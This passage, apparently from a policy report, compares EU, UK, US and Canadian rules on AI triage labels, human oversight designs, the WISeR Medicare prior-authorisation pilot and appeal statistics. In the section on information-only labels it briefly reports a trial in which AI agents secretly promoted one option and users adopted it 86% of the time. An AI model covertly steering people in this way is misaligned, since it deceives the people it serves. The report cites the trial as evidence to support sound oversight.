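If human involvement is meaningful, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, even when the label had a large influence. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule still requires public authorities in these cases to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. The rule comes from a 1976 judgment about Tameside, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to abolish them as previously planned, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary, who, Lord Diplock reasoned, had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

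Huq would extend this duty to the software. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. The more the official relies on it, the more the authority should find out. A Home Office caseworker might then need to know both what is in the migrant's file and how often IPIC is wrong.

This would fill part of the gap, but courts interfere with an authority's inquiries only when no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. Huq thinks this standard can cope with AI, because information about a system's reliability becomes central when an authority depends on that system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is demanding enough. The duty also does not bind private employers.

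### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, which avoids much of the argument about what counts as a decision. Its Annex III names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", along with software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. A triage system that sets an order of priority therefore counts as high-risk even if a doctor decides on the treatment.

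The annex covers many other forms of sorting, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or helps examine asylum, visa or residence applications. It also covers police use of AI to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén makes this kind of assessment, although simple software that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. An AI company's own system for flagging violent chatbot conversations does not clearly fit any of the categories.

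Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
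- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The last of these exemptions is not open to systems that profile people, because the same article makes a listed system high-risk in every case if it does so. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's health, work performance, reliability or behaviour. Triage software that sorts patients by risk or candidates by suitability therefore profiles them. The exemption better suits software that sorts incoming documents by type or finds duplicate applications, which are among the examples in the Act's introductory recitals.

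The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not guarantee that a person will review every label before it takes effect, or review it well.

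These duties also do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The GDPR continues to apply.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about people. Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, health or access to services, whether or not a person oversees the decision. An AI classification can therefore be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision, but a score that is one minor input among many probably would not be.

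The word "action" makes it easier to apply the memorandum to triage, because moving a patient down a queue is an action even if nobody calls it a decision. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum instructs agencies and does not bind private hospitals or employers.

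California's privacy rules give less weight to an output's influence on a human decision. Their requirements on automated decision-making technology apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025. The rules apply to larger businesses, which must comply with these requirements from 1 January 2027.

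The final rules cover cases where a manager approves rejections without analysing them, but not cases where a label strongly influences a properly informed human reviewer. They concern decisions to provide or deny services and opportunities such as loans, housing, education, jobs or health care, so a label that only delays a service may not qualify.

California also has broader rules for hiring. Since October 2025, the state's employment discrimination regulations have covered systems that make a decision or "facilitate" human decision-making about a job or another employment benefit. Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter is therefore covered even if the recruiter reads every application. The regulations mainly prohibit discrimination and do not give applicants a right to a human decision.

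As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law (Senate Bill 24-205) classifies a system as high-risk if it makes an important decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is AI output that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This definition could cover a score that rarely changes anyone's mind. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to reconsider its contents, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on the 2024 definition.

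### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, with some exceptions such as national security systems. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including systems that only produce a related assessment. Government guidance on its scope mentions scores, classifications and intermediate decisions. The directive covers labels assigned before a decision more clearly than the other rules discussed here. Canada's immigration department has published an impact assessment for software that triages visitor visa applications.

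A department must assess each system's impact before using it and assign the system one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements in areas such as outside review and notice to the people affected. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. This requirement does little for someone waiting in a queue, because a person was going to make the final decision anyway. The assessment is more useful because the department has to consider the effects of the label itself.

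### One queue label under seven sets of rules

Suppose hospital software labels each arriving patient "urgent" or "routine". The label sets only the order of the queue, and a clinician eventually sees everyone. The table compares a hospital where the label takes effect automatically with one where a trained nurse first examines the patient and can change the label. It shows the most likely answers, but courts have not settled most of them.

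| Rules | The label takes effect automatically | A nurse checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, after SCHUFA | Covered if the wait affects the patient significantly | Probably not covered, unless the nurse draws strongly on the label |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Covered if the effect is significant, with extra limits on using health data | Not covered if the check is meaningful |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | High-risk | High-risk |
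| US federal memorandum | Covered in a federal hospital | Covered in a federal hospital if the label is still a principal basis for the order |
| California's privacy rules | Probably not covered, because the hospital delays care but does not deny it | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2024 wording | Arguable, because the label affects when patients get care but not whether they do | Arguable for the same reason |
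| Canada's directive | Not covered in an ordinary hospital, because provinces run health care | Not covered in an ordinary hospital |

Having a nurse check the triage label can take it outside the EU and UK rules on automated decisions, but the AI Act still applies because it regulates the use of the software. The quality of the nurse's check therefore matters much more under the GDPR than under the AI Act. If the hospital exaggerates how carefully nurses check the labels, it can wrongly conclude that patients have no right to challenge them. The same exaggeration would not change whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

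In both the EU and the UK, whether an automatic label counts as a significant decision also depends on how long patients wait. In the queueing example, a wrong label delayed an urgent patient by nearly two hours in a busy department but only minutes in a quiet one. The same software could therefore make significant decisions only when the department is busy. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation that cannot confidently tell which people will be significantly affected should apply the safeguards to everyone.

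Some answers change if the queue is not made up of patients. If a Canadian immigration officer uses a similar label to choose which visa application to open next, the federal directive probably applies, because the label helps the officer handle an administrative decision. If a large Californian employer uses one to sort 200 job applications and a recruiter properly reviews all of them, the state's privacy rules do not apply, but its employment regulations do. If the recruiter stops after 20 and the employer rejects the rest, the privacy rules probably cover those 180 rejections, because no person analysed the applications.

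## What kinds of authority can a classification be given?

A hospital that has worked out which laws apply to its triage software still has to choose what the labels are allowed to do. An authority model is the written statement of that choice. For example, a "routine" label could move a patient back in the queue, send her home, or have no effect until a nurse agrees with it.

### What an authority model states

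*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, assigns separate permissions for recommending, approving, stopping, escalating and changing the rules. An authority model for triage should likewise list the effects a label is allowed to have, because an organisation may want it to have one effect and not another. High confidence does not give a model authority, since it "may be certain about a decision it has no right to make" (*Agentic Artifact Creation*, 2026).

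NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) sets out the terms on which England's health service uses DERM, software that assesses suspicious skin lesions. These terms come close to a complete authority model.

| What the model has to state | The terms for DERM |
|---|---|
| What the label may do by itself | Discharge an adult from the urgent cancer pathway if the label is "benign" |
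| What it may not do | Settle a case labelled cancer or pre-cancer, which goes to a dermatologist, or discharge someone with black or brown skin before a professional has checked |
| Who may change it | The professional who reviews the case |
| In which direction | Either way on review, but if a lesion fits several types, the software picks the most severe |
| By when | Within the pathway's general standard of 28 days to diagnose cancer or rule it out |
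| When the grant lapses | NICE reviews it after three years, and may withdraw it sooner if the company stops gathering evidence |

An authority model also specifies who is responsible for the label. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives this responsibility to the senior official in charge of the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else.

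The DERM arrangement is vaguest about what a hospital must show before using the tool without a second reader. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider starting with a professional checking the results and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It does not specify how much evidence that requires. A hospital that checked 300 lesions would expect about 18 cancers, and even if DERM caught all 18, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

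A grant of authority can sensibly lapse when conditions change, as well as on a set date. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) proposes tying each permission to a specific version of the model, its instructions and its rules, so that a change to any of them calls the permission into question. Under the same proposal, a person can merely monitor an action only if there is enough time to stop it before it takes effect. For triage, workload matters too, because a label affects waits far more in a busy department than in a quiet one. A hospital could require a nurse to recheck "routine" labels whenever crowding passes a set level.

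### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how American law handles such delegation. The paper is about using AI to govern other AI, and Caputo calls it preliminary, but much of it applies to triage.

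When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. "Prioritise by risk" would be a poor principle for triage software, because it lets the vendor choose which risks count and how much. "Put anyone with at least a 5% chance of needing critical care in the urgent queue" is a limit somebody can check. On questions of major importance, Congress must be especially explicit about what it is delegating. Deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm seems to be such a question, and an organisation that accepts a vendor's default threshold has delegated that decision without saying so.

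Agencies must also give their true reasons for acting, not plausible ones made up afterwards. If a clinic set its threshold at 20% because staff could read only 1,000 cases, it should record that reason, even if a clinical justification would sound better.

Courts often can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer, but they can check what it considered. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices did not need to know which device worked best. Similarly, a hospital's board can ask whether anyone compared two thresholds, and read the record of the comparison, without understanding the model.

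American agencies also have to let people comment on many rules before they take effect, partly because those people may know things the agency doesn't. Families in Telangana could have warned officials that a system matching people by name would confuse Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali.

The comparison between software and an official is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. An official can explain why they acted, but software's explanation of a score may be the kind of after-the-fact justification that the rule forbids. A reviewer can most easily test the reasons people gave for choosing the threshold and the training data and for excluding certain groups.

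The six designs below give a label different amounts of authority. An organisation can combine them, and often should, because it may be safe to let a label move someone up a queue but not to let it dismiss them.

### Information only

The label appears beside the file and has no other effect. A person reads every file and decides. The university admissions office worked this way, and its officers made nearly the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw.

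This design fails when readers rely on the label more than the organisation realises. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which each AI agent had a secret instruction to promote one option, and the people using the agents picked that option in 86% of cases. That is only an agreement rate, but it is a reason to measure the influence of an "information only" label rather than assume it has none. The design also saves no reading time, and a busy office may start using the scores to decide which files to skip.

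### Ordering without exclusion

The label sets the order in which people read the cases, and people read all of them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this design for humanitarian aid. It describes a small model that ranks households for assistance under the rule that the system "may build a queue for human review" but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak argues for a hard rule because automated welfare systems in the Netherlands, Australia and Jordan harmed people.

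The design fails when staff or money run out before the end of the queue. Suppose three reviewers, who together read 90 cases a day, have a fixed queue of 10,000, of which 1,875 are flagged. They read the flagged cases first, finishing them in 21 working days and the rest by day 111. An urgent case without a flag waits 66 days on average, compared with 56 if staff had taken the cases in random order. If the budget runs out after day 60, the last 4,600 cases are never reviewed, even though none was rejected because of its label.

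The measure used to order the queue also matters. AllotNet's planner ranks pairs of households and aid packages by how much need each dollar relieves. A household of eight adults costs about 3.2 times as much to support as a household of two, but meeting the same share of its needs counts as the same amount of relief, so large households tend to rank lower.

Nowak ran the planner on four household surveys, with a budget covering a quarter of the households' three-month shortfall. The planner left out between 23% and 78% of the worst-off households, though any method would leave some out with so little money. In the survey from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, it left out 64%, while giving cash first to the households with the poorest diets would have left out 38%. In Kismayo, Somalia, the planner did better than the diet-based method, leaving out 23% compared with 43%.

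Nowak reports these results and says that anyone working through the queue needs to know what it ranks. But a reviewer who knows this still needs the power to reorder the list and some money to spend on cases further down. AllotNet has not been tested in the field, and Nowak trained it entirely on synthetic data.

### Raising priority but never lowering it

The label can raise a case's priority or trigger an extra check, and a case without the label keeps the priority it already had. People handle every case as before. The sepsis alerts in Houston worked roughly like this, so a patient with sepsis who got no alert lost at most an earlier warning.

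In a shared queue, however, moving some patients up makes the others wait longer, as in the example of the busy clinician. To keep its promise, the organisation has to give the cases it moves up their own staff or guarantee everyone a maximum wait. If extra reviewers took the 1,875 flagged cases above, an urgent case without a flag would wait 45 days on average, compared with 56 days without triage.

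The design can also fail through too many alerts, because staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one.

### A person's judgement first

The reviewer reads the case and records a view before seeing the AI's label. If the two differ, a predetermined rule applies. For example, the rule could be to use the more urgent of the two or to have a second person decide.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for radiology in which the software alerts the clinician only when they have missed a lesion that it detected with high confidence. The laboratory study with invented criminal cases supports putting the person's view first, though the effect on officials with a real caseload is still unknown.

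This design fails if reviewers enter a perfunctory view just to see the label, or if they record a careful view and then drop it as soon as the label differs. An organisation can detect the second problem by counting how often reviewers switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The design cannot help when the file lacks the important fact, because the reviewer and the software will probably make the same mistake. Like the information-only design, it also doesn't reduce the amount reviewers have to read.

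### Automatic handling above a tested level of reliability

The label takes effect automatically where tests have shown the software to be reliable, and people decide the remaining cases. DERM's discharges and German tax assessment are two examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* reports that German law has allowed fully automated tax assessment since 2017, but an official must manually check any return the software flags as risky. The software looks for risks of tax evasion, so it may miss taxpayers who have paid too much.

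*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for deciding whether to give a hospital's software this authority. The researchers work at a Chinese hospital and at Mindray, a medical equipment company. In their main tests, a small AI model that runs on the hospital's own computers questions a patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The label determines whether the hospital accepts that diagnosis without review or sends the case to a clinician.

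The protocol works in five steps.

1. The model rates whether the evidence it has gathered is enough for a diagnosis. It does this without seeing its own diagnosis or reasoning, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't raise the rating.
2. Before launch, the hospital takes 120 to 300 past cases with known answers and ranks them by this rating. It has already committed to accepting the top 50%, and the rating at that point becomes the threshold.
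3. The hospital counts how many diagnoses in the top half were right. It then calculates a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the worst true accuracy that would fit the result. The software passes if this bound is at least 95%.
4. If it fails, the hospital repeats the test with the model working through each case five times and giving a consensus answer.
5. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician.

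The test is stricter than "95% correct" suggests. With 300 past cases, the software accepts 150 and may get at most three of them wrong. If it got four wrong, it would fail despite being 97.3% accurate on those cases, because four errors in 150 cases don't rule out a true accuracy below 95%.

The hospital has to fix the 50% in advance. Otherwise it could try many thresholds, some of which would pass by luck, and keep the one that lets the software handle the most cases. Qiu and colleagues found that searching for a threshold this way made the software miss its target much more often on new cases.

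They simulated the whole process 200 times on each of several sets of past cases. On common emergency conditions, the software passed the first test in 196 runs. On abdominal pain, where several illnesses look alike, it passed the first test in only 35 runs, but it passed in nearly all the others when the consensus of five attempts was used. In seven runs, the protocol approved software that then fell short of 95% on new cases. On a mixed set of cases from many specialties, every run sent every case to clinicians, even with a stronger model and the target lowered to 90%.

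Repeating a classification helps only when the errors are random. When the researchers removed the scans from liver cancer records, the model often made the same mistake all five times. Even with complete records, all the liver cases it accepted had the more common of two cancers, so its 98.9% accuracy on those cases doesn't show how well it classifies patients with the rarer one.

The protocol also changes what reviewers see. Of the 551 emergency cases, the software accepted 276 and got three wrong. The other 275 went to clinicians, and the model's diagnosis was wrong in 85 of them. A reviewer who starts from the model's diagnosis would therefore start from a wrong one almost a third of the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the diagnosis from reviewers.

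All of this was simulated. In the emergency cases, an AI model played the patients, no clinician reviewed the cases the software referred, and nobody measured how long such reviews would take. Under the protocol, hospitals are meant to commit to a rule before they see results, but the researchers registered their own study after they had finished most of the analyses.

A hospital could not use the 95% target for a "routine" label. In the caseload of 10,000, 8,075 of the 8,125 unflagged cases are routine, so those labels are 99.4% accurate and would easily meet the target, even though the other 50 cases are urgent. For a label used to dismiss people, the target should limit how many urgent cases are missed.

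### Full automation with a right to challenge

The label takes effect in every case, and a person reviews it only if somebody objects. This works well when people will notice an error and the organisation can correct it. For example, a customer who gets someone else's electricity bill will probably complain.

It fails when the people affected don't know that anything went wrong, or can't wait for an answer. The Austrian customer with the score of 403 objected and got a better score, but had already signed a more expensive contract.

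The person who receives the objection may also be unable to act on it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five in banking. Software approved or refused loans, and the bank staff had to explain the results to customers. So few interviews can't show how common this is. An organisation that offers a right to challenge should check that whoever receives the challenge can change the outcome or reach someone who can.

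### The designs on one caseload

The table shows the results of applying each design to the caseload of 10,000, in which the software flags 1,875 cases and misses 50 urgent ones among the other 8,125. The figures hold if staff recognise every flagged urgent case and an independent reading catches 60% of the unflagged urgent ones. Waits are calculated for three reviewers reading 90 cases a day.

| Design | Cases people read | Urgent cases found among the 50 | Evidence so far |
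|---|---|---|---|
| People read flagged cases only | 1,875 | 0 | In wide use |
| The same, plus a random 4% audit of the rest | 2,200 | About 2 | In use, mostly to measure errors |
| Information only | 10,000 | Up to 30, fewer if the label sways readers | Field experiments |
| Ordering without exclusion | 10,000 | Up to 30, after 66 days on average | Queues in use, aid version tested only on synthetic and survey data |
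| Raising priority only | 10,000 | Up to 30, after 45 days if extra staff take the flagged cases | Alerts in use |
| A person's judgement first | 10,000 | 30 | Laboratory experiments |
| Automatic handling of the 5,000 clearest cases | 5,000 | 27 | DERM and German tax in use, online experiment on fact-checking, hospital protocol simulated |
| Full automation with a right to challenge | Only the objections | 5, if one in ten people objects | In use, known mainly from complaints and court cases |

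Auditors review 325 cases and find about two urgent ones, provided they examine each case thoroughly enough to recognise them. The other 48 urgent cases benefit only if the organisation acts on the result, for instance by lowering the threshold or ending the grant.

A second, independent reading of all the unflagged cases finds 30 of the 50 missed urgent cases but requires 8,125 readings. At 12 minutes each, that is 1,625 hours, or 54 hours for every urgent case found. The second reading is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least about 270 times as bad as a wasted reading. An organisation that puts the figure at 19 would not do it, but a service looking for cancers might.

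If only five of the 50 urgent cases are among the clearest 5,000, handling those 5,000 automatically looks much better, because people read 3,125 unflagged cases instead of 8,125 and still find 27 urgent ones. The organisation would have to establish that the number is that low. To show that no more than one in 500 of the 5,000 cases is urgent, it would need to examine about 1,500 of them and find no urgent ones. Even if the true rate were the assumed one in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no urgent cases only about 22% of the time. Good software would therefore usually fail this test, and the organisation would need a larger sample to give it a fair chance.

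### Do strict limits bring back the backlog?

In four of the designs, people read all 10,000 cases, which takes three reviewers 111 working days. These designs may be of little use to an organisation that bought triage software because its staff couldn't keep up.

Skin cancer referrals show how serious this objection is. According to a 2021 report cited by NICE, England's health service had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies. NHS England reports that more than 650,000 people joined the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and about 120,000 of them waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. It estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. If a professional has to check every one of those discharges, much of the benefit disappears, and people with painful conditions such as psoriasis keep waiting behind patients with harmless moles. Jia and colleagues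 make the same argument for healthcare in general, and add that there is little evidence that a human check on every case improves results.

One reply is that a person can approve a rule instead of each case. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way. It proposes giving software a defined range of permitted actions. The software acts within that range and checks with a person at its edge. Outside the range, it either escalates the case or does nothing. More serious actions require greater confidence that they are permitted. Staff then spend their time testing the rule and handling cases near its limits.

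Many limits also take little staff time. An expiry date takes almost none, and the 4% audit takes 65 hours, compared with 375 for the flagged cases. A requirement to read everything recreates the backlog, so an organisation should reserve it for effects that need it. Caputo similarly warns that agencies lose their usefulness if courts and legislators interfere too much.

The objection still applies when software loses its authority. Under the protocol Qiu and colleagues propose, if the software fails a test, clinicians must review every case instead of half of them. A hospital that had cut its staff in the meantime could not review them all, and would be tempted to run the test again. On the abdominal pain cases, the software passed the first test in 17.5% of single attempts, but with five independent attempts it would pass at least once about 62% of the time. An authority model should therefore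 limit how often the organisation may retest, and state who will review the cases if the software loses its authority.

### How to choose

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* grades automated systems partly by how lasting their effects are. Its scale runs from little impact, where effects are reversible and brief, to very high impact, where they are irreversible and perpetual. For triage, it also matters how much harm a delay does, whether anyone will notice a mistake, and how many cases people can read. The rule proposed below combines these considerations, but nobody has tested it as a whole. An organisation should apply it separately to each effect of a label.

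1. **Reversibility.** If nobody could undo the effect before it caused serious harm, the label should not have that effect by itself. A person should judge the case first, or the label should only be able to raise priority.
2. **Harm from delay.** If waiting for a person would do more harm than a false alarm, the label should act at once to protect the person, and someone should check it afterwards.
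3. **Visibility of errors.** If the people affected would notice a mistake and could easily object, a right to challenge may be enough. Otherwise the organisation has to look for mistakes itself, and should automate only what it has tested.
4. **Reviewer capacity.** Multiply the number of cases that the design sends to people by the minutes that a proper reading takes. If staff don't have the time, choose a design that needs fewer readings or reduce what the label can do. Don't shorten the readings until they catch nothing.

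If the software recommends level 2 for the woman with stomach pain, it should move her up immediately, because delay could harm her and a clinician will soon see whether the label was wrong. If it recommends level 4, a mistake might not be noticed until after she has gone home. The nurse should therefore choose a level before seeing the software's, which takes little extra work because the nurse is examining her anyway.

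An insurer can safely let software approve a claim for a $350 blood test. Where the law allows it, software could perhaps refuse the claim too, since the patient will notice the bill and the insurer can still pay it later. But if the patient objects to a refusal, the insurer should collect the medical records itself, so that the patient doesn't spend seven months fighting for the money.

The recruiter with 200 applications has the hardest case. A rejection is usually final, rejected applicants can't tell whether the ranking was wrong, and a short delay does little harm. These are reasons to read every application, which would take ten afternoons at 20 per afternoon. An employer that will pay for only two afternoons could read the top 30 applications and ten chosen at random from the rest, but it should acknowledge that its software rejected the remaining 160.

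## How can someone be held to account for what a classification did?

If one of the 160 applicants whom the software rejected wants to complain, she needs a way to contest her ranking. If the employer insists that the ranking was sound, an outsider such as a regulator needs to be able to see how the software ranked her. If the ranking unfairly kept her from getting the job, someone has to be held accountable.

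An organisation can solve one of these problems without solving the others. A patient can win an appeal against an insurer without anyone finding out why the software picked her claim. An inspector can reconstruct a case perfectly, but a year too late to help. A hospital can pay compensation for a delay without changing the threshold.

### No letter to appeal against

A person who contests a decision usually starts from a letter that gives the result, the reasons and a deadline for appealing. Triage seldom produces such a letter. Unless somebody tells her, the woman with stomach pain in the crowded waiting room doesn't know that she is at level 4, or that level 2 would have put her at the front. A rejected applicant does get a letter, but it probably won't mention that no recruiter opened her file.

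A delay is harder to contest than a refusal because nothing marks the moment when it becomes wrong. In the queueing example's busy department, a wrong label makes an urgent patient wait nearly two hours longer, but she can't tell how much of her wait comes from the label rather than the crowd. A formal complaint would also take far longer than the wait.

A hospital could tell patients their triage level on arrival and let them ask for a recheck. Many would ask, and each recheck would take a nurse away from another patient. The hospital might therefore limit rechecks to people whose symptoms have changed, which would still help more than a complaints form.

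### WISeR: an appeal that starts with an unpaid treatment

An appeal can be roundabout even when there is a refusal to appeal against, as in a pilot run by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen treatments that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A technology company in each state reviews the cases, using tools such as AI.

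The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the review procedure. The treatment and the state determine which cases a company reviews. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. Before refusing a request on medical grounds, the company must have a clinician confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors can earn an exemption if they have made at least ten requests and have an approval rate of 90%, or less if the company chooses.

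After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. But the formal right of appeal applies only to a denied claim, not to a refusal in advance. To get a denied claim, the doctor has to provide the treatment anyway and bill Medicare, which will then refuse to pay. If the doctor won't take that risk, the patient has no formal appeal.

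The companies earn money only from refusals. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company 25% of the treatment's typical cost in the area, after subtracting a discount for savings that Medicare was already making. If the treatment costs $2,000 and the discount is 10%, the company earns $450 for refusing it. A poor quality score cuts the fee by at most 10%, to $405, so a company with the worst score could make up the loss with about 11% more refusals.

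If the doctor resubmits within 120 days and gets approval, or the patient wins an appeal, the company loses the fee. This gives it a reason to avoid refusals that somebody will overturn, but it earns the same fee for a wrong refusal that nobody contests as for a correct one.

CMS disputes that the companies have an incentive to refuse. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agency believes that the payments reward companies for getting each case right the first time. CMS says it will monitor refusals, cut payments if it finds deficiencies, and remove a company if necessary. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the pilot "horrendous".

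Many of the early problems were delays, which patients could not appeal. CMS expects an answer within three days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March 2026. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix, in Washington, had sent some blank or incomplete ones. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed the short time it had to start up and said its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review.

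Senator Cantwell's office, which is critical of the pilot, published figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Approvals there took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three days before WISeR, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections without a refusal they could contest.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If both figures cover the same requests, more than half of those not approved at first were approved later. Some may have been held back only because a document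 was missing.

WISeR seems to have reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted treatments fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out hardly changed, which suggests that the pilot caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter, and Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the treatments patients missed would have been wasteful.

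The main question about WISeR therefore remains open, because a good filter and a bad one would both reduce treatment. CMS's letters don't answer it either, because they don't show what happened to individual patients. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026.

### What a successful appeal says about the others

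More data exist for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

Of every 1,000 denials, people appealed only 115. About 93 of those appeals succeeded and 22 failed, and nobody re-examined the other 885 denials. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 93 to 978, so the success rate of about 80% on appeal doesn't show that 80% of all denials were wrong.

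The true figure depends on how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. The table is based on the assumption that appeals always reach the right answer.

| Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93 |
| 50% | About 186 |
| 30% | About 310 |
| 11.5%, the same as everyone else | 807 |

The low figures are plausible if doctors appeal mainly when they expect to win, and the higher ones if appeals depend on whether the patient is well enough to fight and the doctor has staff to do the paperwork. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent a document that the first reviewer never had.

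Even people who follow the subject confuse the share of appealed denials that are overturned with the share of all denials that are overturned. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* says a 2018 government report found that 75% of denied requests "were overturned on appeal". The report's 75% referred only to appealed denials, which were about 1% of the total.

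A patient with a denial can still infer from a high success rate that appealing is probably worthwhile, and an insurer can infer that something is wrong with its first review or with the information it collects. To estimate the error rate across all denials, the insurer would have to give independent reviewers a random sample of the 885 denials that nobody appealed, much like an audit of unflagged cases.

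The gap is probably wider for triage labels. People appealed only about a tenth of these denials, even though insurers must notify patients of them. An organisation that never tells people their labels will get few complaints, whether the labels are good or bad.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

Someone who learns about a label still needs to understand it well enough to challenge it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment.

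The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that this means a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A company can't satisfy the rule by handing over a formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither would let an ordinary person see what happened. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

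A hospital might tell the woman with stomach pain that the software recommended level 4 because her pulse, breathing and blood pressure were normal, and that a pulse above a certain rate would have led to level 2. She could then point out that the nurse had entered her pulse incorrectly, or that she takes a drug that slows it.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold information on that ground. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. A national law can't decide the outcome in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

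The ruling covers only automated decisions, so it applies to a triage label only if the label counts as one under SCHUFA. An explanation of how the software used someone's data may also leave out part of what happened to her. For example, if staff read a fixed number of cases a day, other people's scores also affect whether they reach hers.

### The contents of a record

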